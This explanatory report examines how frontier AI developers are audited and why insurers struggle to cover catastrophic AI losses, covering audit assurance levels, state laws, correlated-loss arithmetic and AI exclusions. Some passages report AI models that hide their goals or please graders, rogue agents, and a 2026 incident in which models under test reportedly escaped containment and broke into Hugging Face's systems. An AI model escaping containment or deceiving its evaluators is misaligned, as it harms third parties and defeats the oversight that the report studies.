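The biggest step is between the first two levels. An AAL-1 auditor largely takes the company's word for how it works. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, looks at the records behind a release decision, and asks staff whether events happened as recorded. In the example from the last section, where a developer's tests show that a model helps with biological weapons, an AAL-1 auditor might run a standard set of biology questions and find the same ability. An AAL-2 auditor could also find out whether managers had delayed the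 release as their policy required or had quietly reinterpreted the threshold, though neither auditor would be likely to catch a company determined to lie.

At AAL-4, auditors assume the company is trying to deceive them. The paper compares this level to checking compliance with arms-control agreements, and suggests governments might one day need it to verify a deal between the United States and China.

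All four levels concern the whole company to some extent, because a sound finding about one product can mislead people about the company. The paper calls this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might examine a well-guarded chatbot while a more dangerous model with fewer restrictions runs on the research network. Changing the settings after the audit can also mislead people. A certificate that covers only products leaves these gaps open, and even an AAL-1 audit closes few of them.

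The paper states that frontier auditing as it defines the term "does not yet exist", but also counts METR's October 2025 review for Anthropic among the first audits at AAL-1. This is probably because AAL-1, as the paper concedes, falls short of what some other professions would call an audit. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

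METR's report on four developers goes beyond AAL-1 in one respect, since it examined the companies' internal use of AI rather than a single system. It still seems to fall short of AAL-2, because the window was only four weeks and nothing published indicates that METR repeated the companies' own tests. The investigation at OpenAI had unusually deep access to one event but no access to the training that preceded it. Neither fits the scale neatly, which also suggests a minor weakness in the scale.

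Auditors mainly lack people, agreed methods, and a right of access that continues after an unwelcome finding. A lack of money alone doesn't explain the shortfall. By the paper's estimates, which it describes as very uncertain, the money METR raised in six months would pay for more than a hundred AAL-1 audits, and there are only a few frontier developers.

Fear of leaks is one reason developers refuse access. AVERI tested a way to address it in a pilot with Google and published the results in August 2026. According to MINT Research, the test ran in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment, so that Google couldn't see the test questions and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model, and neither side published a score. AVERI took no payment. Like METR, it refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts free model access.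 Brundage has suggested that the industry could pool its funding, or that companies could pay for auditors without choosing them.

### What the law contributed by late 2026

The European Union had the most direct requirement for outside evaluation. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to AVERI's account in MINT Research. The European Commission's power to fine providers of such models was due to begin in August 2026. The Code might explain some of the access that developers granted that year, but this is a guess, since METR's summary of its work with the four companies doesn't mention the Code.

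In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended SB 53 to require annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law instead requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model, and to state how far third-party evaluators were involved (DLA Piper, 2025). A developer that used none can comply by reporting that. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that, without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only against fairly egregious violations.

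The July breach showed another gap, since it reportedly fell outside SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). California's attorney general still sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*). Such a lawsuit could give developers a stronger reason to bring in outsiders than the disclosure rule does, but this one came too late to explain any of the work described here.

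New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has no audit requirement either. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which AVERI endorsed and the governor signed in July 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this duty a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, so in late 2026 it had prompted preparation at most.

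The Illinois penalties are modest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is about what an AAL-2 audit might cost, and at most 0.2% of a covered developer's yearly revenue. The auditor checks compliance with the statute and can do so without testing the model. Federal pressure was newer still and consisted mainly of the voluntary pledges in the White House accord.

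### Whether developers do it for their customers

A developer might welcome evaluation by METR or the UK institute partly because a good result helps it sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes a reasonable case that it should. A shared independent assessment would save a bank or a ministry a great deal of work, much as standard assurance reports helped companies adopt cloud computing. Investors worry about AI risks too, and insurers could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. The paper also argues that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. If so, buyers who now ask for a certificate like AIUC-1 might eventually want to know who checked the model.

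There is some evidence that developers seek outside evaluations partly to reassure customers. They often cite outside findings in system cards, the public documents they issue with new models, and a sales team can give those to a customer. Evaluations also take staff time and involve sharing confidential information, so a company presumably expects some benefit. But a result that reassures regulators or reporters could also reassure buyers, and nobody outside the company could tell which motive was behind the evaluation.

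Other evidence suggests that customers are not driving outside evaluation. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, which makes it hard for buyers to judge the assessments. Google and AVERI published their method but withheld the model's score. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites analyses that find public reporting getting worse over time. It also lists stronger incentives for adoption among the most urgent challenges, which suggests that customers do not already supply them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the summary at the front of its *System Card* (2026) began with the evaluations that the company's own scaling policy requires.

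Apollo doubts that even developers would buy its proposed reviews of training. Developers already look hard for faults that make a model less useful, and their own engineers are better placed than outsiders to find them. Outside reviewers are most useful for finding the faults that developers have the least commercial reason to look for, such as a model performing well while hiding its goals. Customers who are happy with the product also have little reason to pay for that search.

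### Against the yardstick

These testers explicitly address catastrophic risk. METR asked about rogue deployments and automated research, and Apollo asked about models that learn to please a grader. They also examined evidence directly, including chains of thought and internal documents that no certifier has to request. However, the developer decided how much the testers saw and could usually end the arrangement.

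Money and market access almost never depended on what outside evaluators found. No sale, insurance premium or investment is known to have depended on their findings, and OpenAI kept the decision to release GPT-5.6 Sol when METR tested it. The pre-release tests by the UK and US governments came closest to being an exception, since developers did fix faults before launch, but the public record doesn't show that either government could have stopped a release.

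Anthropic corrected its written arguments after METR's criticism, and developers fixed some of the problems that government testers found. These fixes changed the models themselves, and taxpayers paid for the tests that led to them.

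## Why insurers struggle to cover catastrophic losses

Findings like METR's would be useful to an insurer only if it covered the harms they concern, and the way insurers set prices makes catastrophes hard to cover.

### How an insurer builds a premium

A premium pays for the claims the insurer expects, its own costs (staff, brokers, lawyers), and a return for the investors whose capital it holds in case claims are higher than expected.

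An insurer with 1,000 policyholders, each with a 1% chance every year of a $10 million loss, would expect ten losses a year and $100 million in claims, or $100,000 per policy. If the losses are independent, meaning that one policyholder's loss doesn't change anyone else's chance of having one, the total varies fairly little from year to year. Its standard deviation, which measures how far annual totals typically are from the average, is about $31 million, and claims exceed $200 million in fewer than one year in 500.

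The insurer is therefore reasonably safe with $100 million of capital on top of the $100 million it collects for expected claims. If investors want 10% a year for putting that capital at risk, the insurer must earn them $10 million, or $10,000 per policy. With $100,000 per policy for expected claims and, say, $60,000 for costs, the premium is $170,000. Expected claims are then about 59% of premiums, near the top of the 40% to 60% range that Trout (2025) gives as the usual target in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

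Now suppose the 1,000 policyholders all run their businesses on the same AI model and have losses only when it fails for all of them at once. Each still has a 1% chance of losing $10 million, and the insurer's average yearly claims are still $100 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. To be able to pay that, it needs $9.9 billion of capital, which at the same 10% return adds $990,000 to each premium. The premium comes to $1.15 million a year, which few customers would pay to insure against a 1% chance of losing $10 million.

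Real risks usually fall between the two cases, but a little correlation does a lot of damage. If the losses of any two policyholders have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

$10 million × √( n p (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) ρ) ),

where n is the number of policies and p the chance of a loss. With 1,000 policies and a correlation of only 0.01, it rises from $31 million to about $104 million. Selling more policies doesn't help much either. When losses are independent, an insurer with 100,000 of these policies has a standard deviation of only about 3% of its expected claims. With a correlation of 0.01 the figure stays near 100% however many policies it sells.

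Insurers normally prepare for bad years by buying insurance from reinsurers, which pool risks across many countries and hazards. CSIS argues that this would not work if one widely used model failed, because the failure could bring thousands of claims from unrelated policyholders. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It concludes that, of the hardest cases, only dependence on a few underlying models is new to insurers. The paper quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one company but cannot readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" that starts with an AI provider's mistake.

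### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurers often judge an unfamiliar risk against criteria from Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. Jia, Eling and Wang applied these criteria to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2025), written for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Jia and colleagues on generative AI |
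|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance and follow some pattern | Hard to judge when users do not check outputs systematically |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can survive | Major problem: faulty or malicious code could disrupt many firms |
| Average loss | Moderate losses per incident | Major problem: fines and misinformation can be very costly |
| Loss frequency | Enough incidents to learn from | Little data now, enough expected in the medium term |
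| Information asymmetry | To know nearly as much about the risk as the customer does | Major problem: insurers struggle to verify how firms manage it |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers costs and that customers can afford | Uncertainty pushes prices up, especially for small firms |
| Acceptable limits | Cover high enough to be worth buying | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
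| Legal permissibility | Settled law | Copyright and liability law are still changing |

Jia and colleagues identify maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the worst problems. CSIS lists loss frequency instead of average loss, but Jia and colleagues expect losses to become frequent enough for insurance. They think older AI built for narrow tasks, such as classification, fits the criteria for insurability relatively well.

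Information asymmetry causes both moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss, and adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Jia and colleagues found hints of adverse selection in a survey of 600 businesses, where firms that had already suffered severe AI failures were more interested in insurance. A frontier developer would know far more than its insurer, since even METR, which had unusual access, saw only what developers agreed to show it.

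Jia and colleagues call their grading subjective. They also limited it to risks that businesses face and left harms to society for separate study, so generative AI scored this badly on mostly ordinary risks. Catastrophic risks would score worse, especially on frequency. Insurers can expect to see thousands of chatbot errors and learn what they cost, but they could gather similar experience with engineered pandemics only if many occurred.

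### Too large, too correlated, or past paying

At least three obstacles make catastrophic AI risk hard to insure, and more capital would help with only two of them.

A loss may be too large to insure even if it falls on a single company. According to Trout, the largest property and liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, are for a few billion dollars. Some companies combine several policies to reach perhaps $20 billion, which he takes as the limit of what commercial insurers can provide. The whole US property and casualty industry has a surplus of about $1.1 trillion to cover claims of every kind. A large policy could easily cover $1 billion of damage, the amount that counts as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. But the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States roughly $16 trillion, more than fourteen times the industry's surplus.

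Losses may also be too correlated to insure, even if each one is small. If 100,000 firms each lost $1 million on the same day, each claim would be routine, but together they would total $100 billion. Trout roughly estimates that the limits on all US property and casualty policies add up to between $30 trillion and $45 trillion, around thirty or forty times the surplus behind them. Insurers can prudently issue that much coverage only because policyholders will not all claim in the same year.

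Finally, a catastrophe might leave no insurer to pay and no working courts to order payment. Weil includes such cases among the harms he calls "practically noncompensable".

An engineered pandemic would be hard to insure mainly because the losses would be too large. They would also be correlated, with claims on life, health and business policies arriving together. Courts kept working through the coronavirus pandemic, but a much deadlier pathogen might stop them. Insurers do not cover people for harm they cause on purpose, so the person who released the pathogen could not have bought cover for it. If a court held the developer whose model helped responsible for that person's crime, the developer's liability could in principle count as an insurable accident, because it did not intend the attack.

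A widespread cyberattack is the clearest example of correlated losses. Trout collects cost estimates which suggest that insurers would pay for only a small part of the damage. In 2023 the insurer Coalition put insured US losses in a once-in-250-years event at about $30 billion. That year Lloyd's published a scenario in which a major attack cost the US economy $1.1 trillion over five years. The estimates describe different events, so they are only roughly comparable. Trout also thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. If hackers working for a government used AI to shut down a power grid, both exclusions might apply.

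The Insurance Journal column *The AI Boom* (2026) argues that cyber insurers depend on customers having time to patch a software flaw between its discovery and its exploitation. The column was a response to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that reportedly found thousands of serious flaws. If AI finds flaws faster than companies can fix them, many customers will be exposed at the same time. This is a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible.

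Loss of control could run into any of these obstacles. If a single agent escaped its test environment and attacked other companies' networks, the harm could fit within a large policy. An insurer would also struggle to call it an intentional act, because the developer did not intend it, even if the model's behaviour looked deliberate. If copies of the model misbehaved in the same way at thousands of customers, the losses would be correlated. If nobody could stop the copies, there might eventually be no survivors to file a claim.

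### When neither the developer nor the insurer can pay

A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Suppose a developer's work has a 0.1% chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm to society is $1 billion a year. If the developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $50 million a year, one-twentieth as much.

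This distorts the developer's decisions about safety. A precaution that cost $100 million a year and halved the chance of disaster would save society an expected $500 million a year but save the developer only $25 million, so a developer that looked only at its own finances would not pay for it. Trout reports that studies of environmental accidents have found strong evidence of this effect.

Insurance can narrow the gap, because an insurer covers losses the developer cannot pay and charges for that cover in advance. But as Weil points out, the insurer is judgment-proof too. If it adds $20 billion of cover to the developer's own $50 billion, its expected payout is $20 million a year, which brings the two companies' total to only $70 million of the $1 billion in expected annual harm. The insurer would lose the same $20 billion whether the catastrophe did $100 billion of harm or $16 trillion,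 so it has no financial reason to offer a discount to a developer that makes the worst case a tenth as bad. For such risks, Weil writes, insurers would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

The cost of capital makes the premium even less sensitive to the developer's risk. If the insurer set aside the full $20 billion for this one developer, a 10% return on that capital would cost $2 billion a year, a hundred times the expected payout. Halving the chance of a catastrophe would take only $10 million off a premium of more than $2 billion. In practice, an insurer would use the same capital to back many unrelated risks and charge far less. The saving would then be a larger share of the premium, but it would still be only around $10 million a year, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing.

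Weil therefore confines his case to the insurable layer, the harms that private capital could pay for. He expects competition to make prices in this layer roughly accurate, because insurers that charge too little lose money on claims and those that charge too much lose customers. If Trout's $20 billion figure is right, the layer includes the lower end of what California counts as a catastrophe but nothing on the scale of a pandemic. It would be even smaller if several developers had losses in the same year, because insurers that could find $20 billion for one might not find that much for each.

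Trout and Weil disagree about how much judgment-proofness matters for frontier developers. Trout concluded that a sudden $20 billion liability would almost certainly not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but plausibly would bankrupt many of the startups. His figures are from mid-2025, and the leading startups have grown a great deal since. He used to agree with Weil that judgment-proofness is the industry's main problem, and was surprised to change his mind. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He thinks the race for market share and founders' overconfidence distort decisions more.

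His argument is persuasive for harms of around $20 billion, the most he thinks insurers could cover. It barely applies to a $1 trillion harm, which would exceed the net assets of every company he considered. Large developers may bear the full cost of accidents up to the insurable limit but only a fraction of any cost above it.

### Prices without loss data

Sceptics also say that insurers cannot price catastrophic AI risk because no such catastrophe has happened, so they have no claims to learn from. Weil replies that an insurer can set a price it is willing to honour without knowing the exact probability, and can charge more where the evidence is thin. He notes that insurers covered satellite launches before there was any history of losses. Insurers have a mixed record with several other catastrophic risks, which Trout examines in an appendix to his article.

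Nuclear power best supports Weil's argument. US utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which private insurers would not offer. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance and had the government cover losses above the insured amount. Insurers then formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which inspects each site and adds a surcharge to the premium based on its engineers' findings. Trout reports that the engineers' ratings correlate with the regulator's own reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private.

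The pool's prices also seem to have been well judged. A 1981 study calculated from the premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the latest government-commissioned estimate was once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers closer to the truth. The comparison somewhat favors the insurers, because the government's estimate dated from 1975 and the study came out two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Premiums also include costs and a return on capital, so a probability calculated from them will be too high unless both are removed. Even so, the insurers did much better than we would expect if they needed a long history of losses to price a risk.

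Before September 2001, US insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even though earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks caused roughly $80 billion of losses, of which $32.5 billion were insured. Insurers responded by excluding terrorism or raising prices sharply. For Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Affordable cover returned only after governments intervened. Specialists now sell models of terrorism risk, which underwriters regard as very uncertain but better than nothing.

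Life insurers came through the coronavirus pandemic fairly well because they had planned for a pandemic using data from past epidemics, and regulators in some places required them to hold capital against that risk. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many that thought their policies excluded pandemics lost in court. Cyber insurers also took unexpected losses because criminals exploited the rushed move to working from home.

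Trout also thinks cyber insurers have handled catastrophic attacks fairly well. The NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, but the industry's claims that year came to only 32.4% of its premiums. Insurers limited their exposure partly through exclusions and low limits on catastrophic losses, though, so the figure doesn't show that they could have paid for a much worse attack.

Trout concludes from these cases that insurers can price "known unknowns", risks they recognise but cannot measure well, but fail with "unknown unknowns", which they have not thought of. He adds that the September 11 attacks and the lockdowns surprised governments and other businesses just as much. The premise that insurers cannot set a price without loss data is therefore too strong. But the nuclear pool, the best example of pricing without it, covers only a limited amount per site, so it learned to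 price only the part of a meltdown's losses that it had agreed to pay. Its maximum cover has not risen substantially since 1957, after inflation.

Frontier AI is also harder to assess than a reactor. Engineers can inspect the same plant year after year, but an AI developer may release several new models during a one-year policy. In Jia and colleagues' study, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine says this makes it difficult to decide when to assess the risk. He adds that insurers can hardly foresee every possible incident, because a general-purpose model will respond to almost any request. Weil proposes insuring the developer's operations as a whole and reassessing whenever something important changes, such as when a new frontier training run starts.

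Biological misuse is at least a risk insurers can identify, though not fully measure, because developers already test for it and publish some of the results. It is much less clear how an AI system might escape control, and an insurer could easily overlook the way it actually happens. If the COVID-19 pandemic is a guide, some of the claims would fall on insurers that never meant to cover AI.

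## What insurers covered, excluded and asked of AI developers

By mid-2026 a business could insure itself against false statements by a chatbot, discrimination by hiring software, or a criminal impersonating its finance director on a video call. Leung and colleagues reviewed the market product by product, and their results help show whether it offered any cover for a catastrophe.

### Fifty-five threats and twenty-six products

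The study, dated May 2026, pairs each of 55 ways AI can go wrong with each of 26 insurance items. Fourteen are products or add-ons that offer AI cover. Six are ordinary business policies, such as cyber insurance or directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when people sue a company's managers. The other six are exclusions.

Three people separately coded each pair as affirmative, silent, excluded or no public position. They discussed their disagreements and chose the more cautious reading when they still disagreed. Cover is affirmative if the insurer's public material names the threat or uses wording broad enough to include it. It is silent if the policy neither promises nor refuses to pay, so a claim would depend on how the wording is interpreted. After a deepfake fraud, for example, one policy may clearly pay for the response, while a crime policy leaves it uncertain whether the insurer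 would reimburse money that an employee wired to the criminals.

The threats fall into eight groups.

| Group | Threats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Applications built on language models | 11 | A chatbot invents a legal case |
| AI agents | 14 | An attacker redirects an agent to a new goal |
| Links between agents and their tools | 4 | An attacker takes over a server that supplies the tools |
| Older machine learning | 6 | A model grows less accurate as conditions change |
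| AI operations and supply chain | 4 | Someone tampers with the underlying model |
| People and misuse | 5 | A fraudster clones an executive's voice |
| Systemic risk | 1 | Thousands of firms depend on one model |
| Add-on skills for agents | 10 | A downloaded add-on hides malicious code |

Of the 1,430 pairs, the study codes 243 as affirmative, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. For the other 969, insurers had taken no public position, often because the product has nothing to do with the threat. Slightly more than half of the pairs on which insurers had taken a position were affirmative.

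Copyright infringement and evasion were the most widely covered risks, with nine products each. Evasion means fooling a model with doctored input, for instance to get past an identity check. Invented facts, leaks of sensitive information and poisoned training data followed with eight each. Insurers can usually contain losses from these ordinary AI risks within a policy limit.

Insurers did not always offer the most cover for the most common harms. In a companion paper, Leung and three co-authors compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy, although the records contained no case of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. The records probably understate drift because it rarely makes the news, but the mismatch is large enough to suggest that insurers partly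 chose to cover what was easy to define and sell.

The study's main limitation is that it codes insurers' public statements rather than their contracts. If a product page names hallucination, the pair counts as affirmative even though nobody has checked the policy wording, so the researchers treat their affirmative count as an upper bound. The coding can be generous. For example, AIUC, the startup behind the AIUC-1 certificate, publicly describes its liability policy as covering agents that hallucinate, infringe copyright or leak data. The study codes the policy as affirmative for 44 of the 55 threats because it reads AIUC's broad language about agent failure as including many others, though the contract may cover fewer.

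### How near "rogue agents" comes

None of the 55 threats is a mass-casualty attack, help with a biological or chemical weapon, or a dangerous capability in the model itself. The researchers took most of the threats from catalogues that security specialists maintain to help businesses protect their software, so these omissions don't show that insurers refused coverage. A broadly worded policy might still pay part of a claim for mass casualties.

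Several threats on the list resemble parts of catastrophic risk, though. The full matrix gives these counts for them.

| Threat | Affirmative | Silent | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| AI worms | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Cascading failure | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Getting past a model's safety filters | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| AI used for hacking | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dependence on a few models | 0 | 4 | 0 |

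The threat of "rogue agents" sounds most like loss of control. Five products explicitly cover it, from three specialists (AIUC, Armilla and Testudo), the cyber insurer Coalition, and a Lloyd's syndicate that insures autonomous systems. Technology liability and directors' and officers' policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. Two exclusions from the insurer W. R. Berkley remove cover for it, as do exclusions in policies for design professionals such as engineers.

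The rogue-agent threat comes from a list about agentic applications, which businesses use for their own tasks. A typical claim might involve a purchasing agent that ignores its spending limit and orders $2 million of steel. Catastrophic loss of control would require an agent that its operators could not stop, and probably far more victims. AIUC offers up to $50 million in coverage, which is 5% of California's SB 53 threshold of $1 billion in property damage for a catastrophic incident. A rogue-agent policy could therefore cover losses from an early, contained loss of control.

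The affirmative codes for hacking mostly concern the victims. One of the three, a standard cyber policy, covers the company that was hacked. That company's insurer has a reason to ask about its passwords and backups, but no direct influence over the developer whose model the attacker used.

No product affirmatively covered the risk of depending on a few models. Four neither expressly covered nor excluded a single customer's claim after a shared model failed, and none covered the combined losses of many customers.

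### What OpenAI and Anthropic could buy

Specialist AI policies had low limits compared with a frontier developer's potential losses. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer, while lawsuits already run into billions of dollars.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the Financial Times report included conflicting figures, so the exact amount is uncertain. Even $300 million would be only 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout takes as the maximum that commercial insurers could assemble for one company. Insurers seem to have stopped long before they ran out of capital, presumably because they did not trust their estimates of the risk.

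OpenAI was considering self-insurance, which would mean setting aside money for losses from the roughly $60 billion that investors had supplied. Self-insurance avoids moral hazard until the money runs out, because the company pays for its own accidents. But it leaves no outside insurer with a reason to inspect the company, refuse to renew its policy or raise its premium.

Anthropic's largest known loss was the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a copyright lawsuit over the text it had used for training. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) calls this the largest copyright settlement in history and says it was unclear how much Anthropic would pay itself. The later *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) says that insurance did not pay for all of it. The settlement was five times OpenAI's reported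 cover, so a frontier developer could exhaust its insurance on an ordinary lawsuit before any catastrophe occurred.

By late 2026, however, Anthropic needed insurers' money much less. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It could now pay from cash the sudden $20 billion liability that Trout thought might bankrupt many startups, although Mowshowitz also counts about $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power. Insurance would mostly be a convenience for losses that insurers could cover, and the company could not buy cover for larger ones.

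### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

Companies must register shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling them to the American public, and Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. In it, Anthropic warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

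*Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists hostile use, replication, weapons applications and autonomous operation as concerns. The company says that its most capable models could give useful help to people seeking dangerous weapons, and that its safeguards might fail. It also warns that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, and tells investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

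Prospectuses are poor evidence of how likely a disaster is, because securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks and their lawyers tend to list everything a disappointed shareholder might later sue over. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus instead plays down the danger to make the company sound normal, and mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

The statement about insurance is better evidence, since Anthropic has bought insurance and knows what insurers offered it. The expertise mentioned in the statement matters as much as the capacity. More capital would let insurers pay larger claims, but an insurer that doesn't understand how a model might escape control cannot tell a developer how to prevent it.

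Anthropic also tells investors that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if its evaluations or monitoring show a need for more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. Proponents of insurance want premium discounts to offset such harm, but according to the prospectus, insurers might be unable to offer the cover, let alone discount it.

Directors' and officers' insurance may become more important after the shares are on sale. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this cover. If a concealed danger came to light and the share price fell, shareholders could sue the managers, and the insurers would pay for at least part of the defence. The insurers would therefore have a financial reason to care whether a developer describes its risks honestly. They might also exclude AI, as W. R. Berkley's broadest wording already does for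 this type of policy.

Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses of other parties with no limit on the amount. They probably cover less than the term suggests. Leung and colleagues describe the indemnities that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer customers as narrow protection, mainly against claims over copyright and model outputs. A customer whose agent caused a disaster could not assume that the developer would pay.

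### Exclusion as withdrawal

Most insurers were meanwhile preparing to cover less. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites the technology news outlet The Information, which reported that state commissioners had approved over 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. Insurers had generally not yet used these exclusions, and most existing policies still covered AI at that point.

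Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which covers businesses that injure or kill members of the public. Leung and colleagues count only three threats as clearly excluded by the published wording, but expect the clauses to exclude many more in practice. The exclusions matter more for catastrophic risk than the small count suggests, because a catastrophe would involve such deaths and injuries.

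CSIS calls the result regulation by withdrawal. A growing number of insurers were reserving the right to refuse cover at any price, and insurers were not asking customers to adopt certain precautions in return for cover at a known price.

Withdrawing insurance can control behaviour in some industries. In 2012 the United States and its allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Almost every major oil terminal requires ships to have liability insurance before they dock, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not need insurance to begin a training run, so refusing them cover does not stop one. Withdrawal mainly affects deployers, who may use less AI or use it uninsured. If deployers use less, a developer's sales could eventually fall, but this would happen whether or not the developer had tested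 its models for biological misuse.

Exclusions may also be hard to apply to the worst cases. EconoFact notes that an insurer may struggle to prove that AI helped to carry out a cyberattack or write the malware. If a large attack produced thousands of disputed claims, many insurers could end up covering AI-related losses despite their exclusions. Unlike an exclusion, which gives an insurer grounds to contest a claim after a loss, a condition on cover might have made the loss less likely.

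### What insurers asked for

Some insurers attached conditions to AI cover. CSIS says underwriters at Beazley, a specialist insurer, now ask structured questions about how a customer governs its use of AI, and offer cover only to customers that answer them. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool that screens mortgages, after evaluating the tool itself. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against the AIUC-1 standard.

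These conditions apply to deployers and companies that sell AI products, and can make them keep better records, limit what an agent may do, or test a product before relying on it. Munich Re had good reason to examine a mortgage tool closely, since its failures can be expensive, but the evaluation concerns wrong predictions about borrowers rather than catastrophic risk.

The conditions insurers set for frontier developers are harder to study because policies are private contracts. An insurer could have asked OpenAI who is allowed to start a training run, or how it isolates a model during testing, without outsiders knowing. Public descriptions of OpenAI's insurance are about the amount of cover.

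Suppose an insurer offered Anthropic $300 million of cover, the amount OpenAI reportedly had, on condition that the company keep each new model in a sealed environment for an extra month of testing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day. The whole policy would be worth less than two days' revenue and would pay out only after a large loss. Anthropic might accept the extra month because it thought the precaution wise, but probably not to keep the policy.

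Insurers have more influence when a contract or law requires the policyholder to have cover. CSIS says business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers who can't prove they are insured. A small software firm that loses its policy may lose most of its sales. But a bank that wants access to one of the few leading models is in a weaker position to insist that the developer be insured.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

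In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident is a useful case for studying insurance because containment failed but a court could still resolve the losses.

If the victim of such a break-in has a standard cyber policy, the policy would normally pay to investigate the intrusion and restore the systems, much as it would after an attack by human criminals. The insurer could then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. A developer could face a claim from an insurer it had never dealt with, without having agreed to any conditions beforehand. Frequent claims of this kind would make containment failures more expensive, although a single hosting company's repair costs would be small for OpenAI.

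The developer's own cover is more doubtful. Leung and colleagues found that technology liability policies did not address rogue agents. These policies usually protect a company when its product or service fails a client, but the models at Hugging Face were still being tested and their victim was not a client. A specialist policy for agents might have the same gap if it covered only agents the policyholder had put into service. Product-based certificates can also leave out the period before release, so a developer might pass its audit and stay insured while neither the audit nor the insurance covered its most dangerous work.

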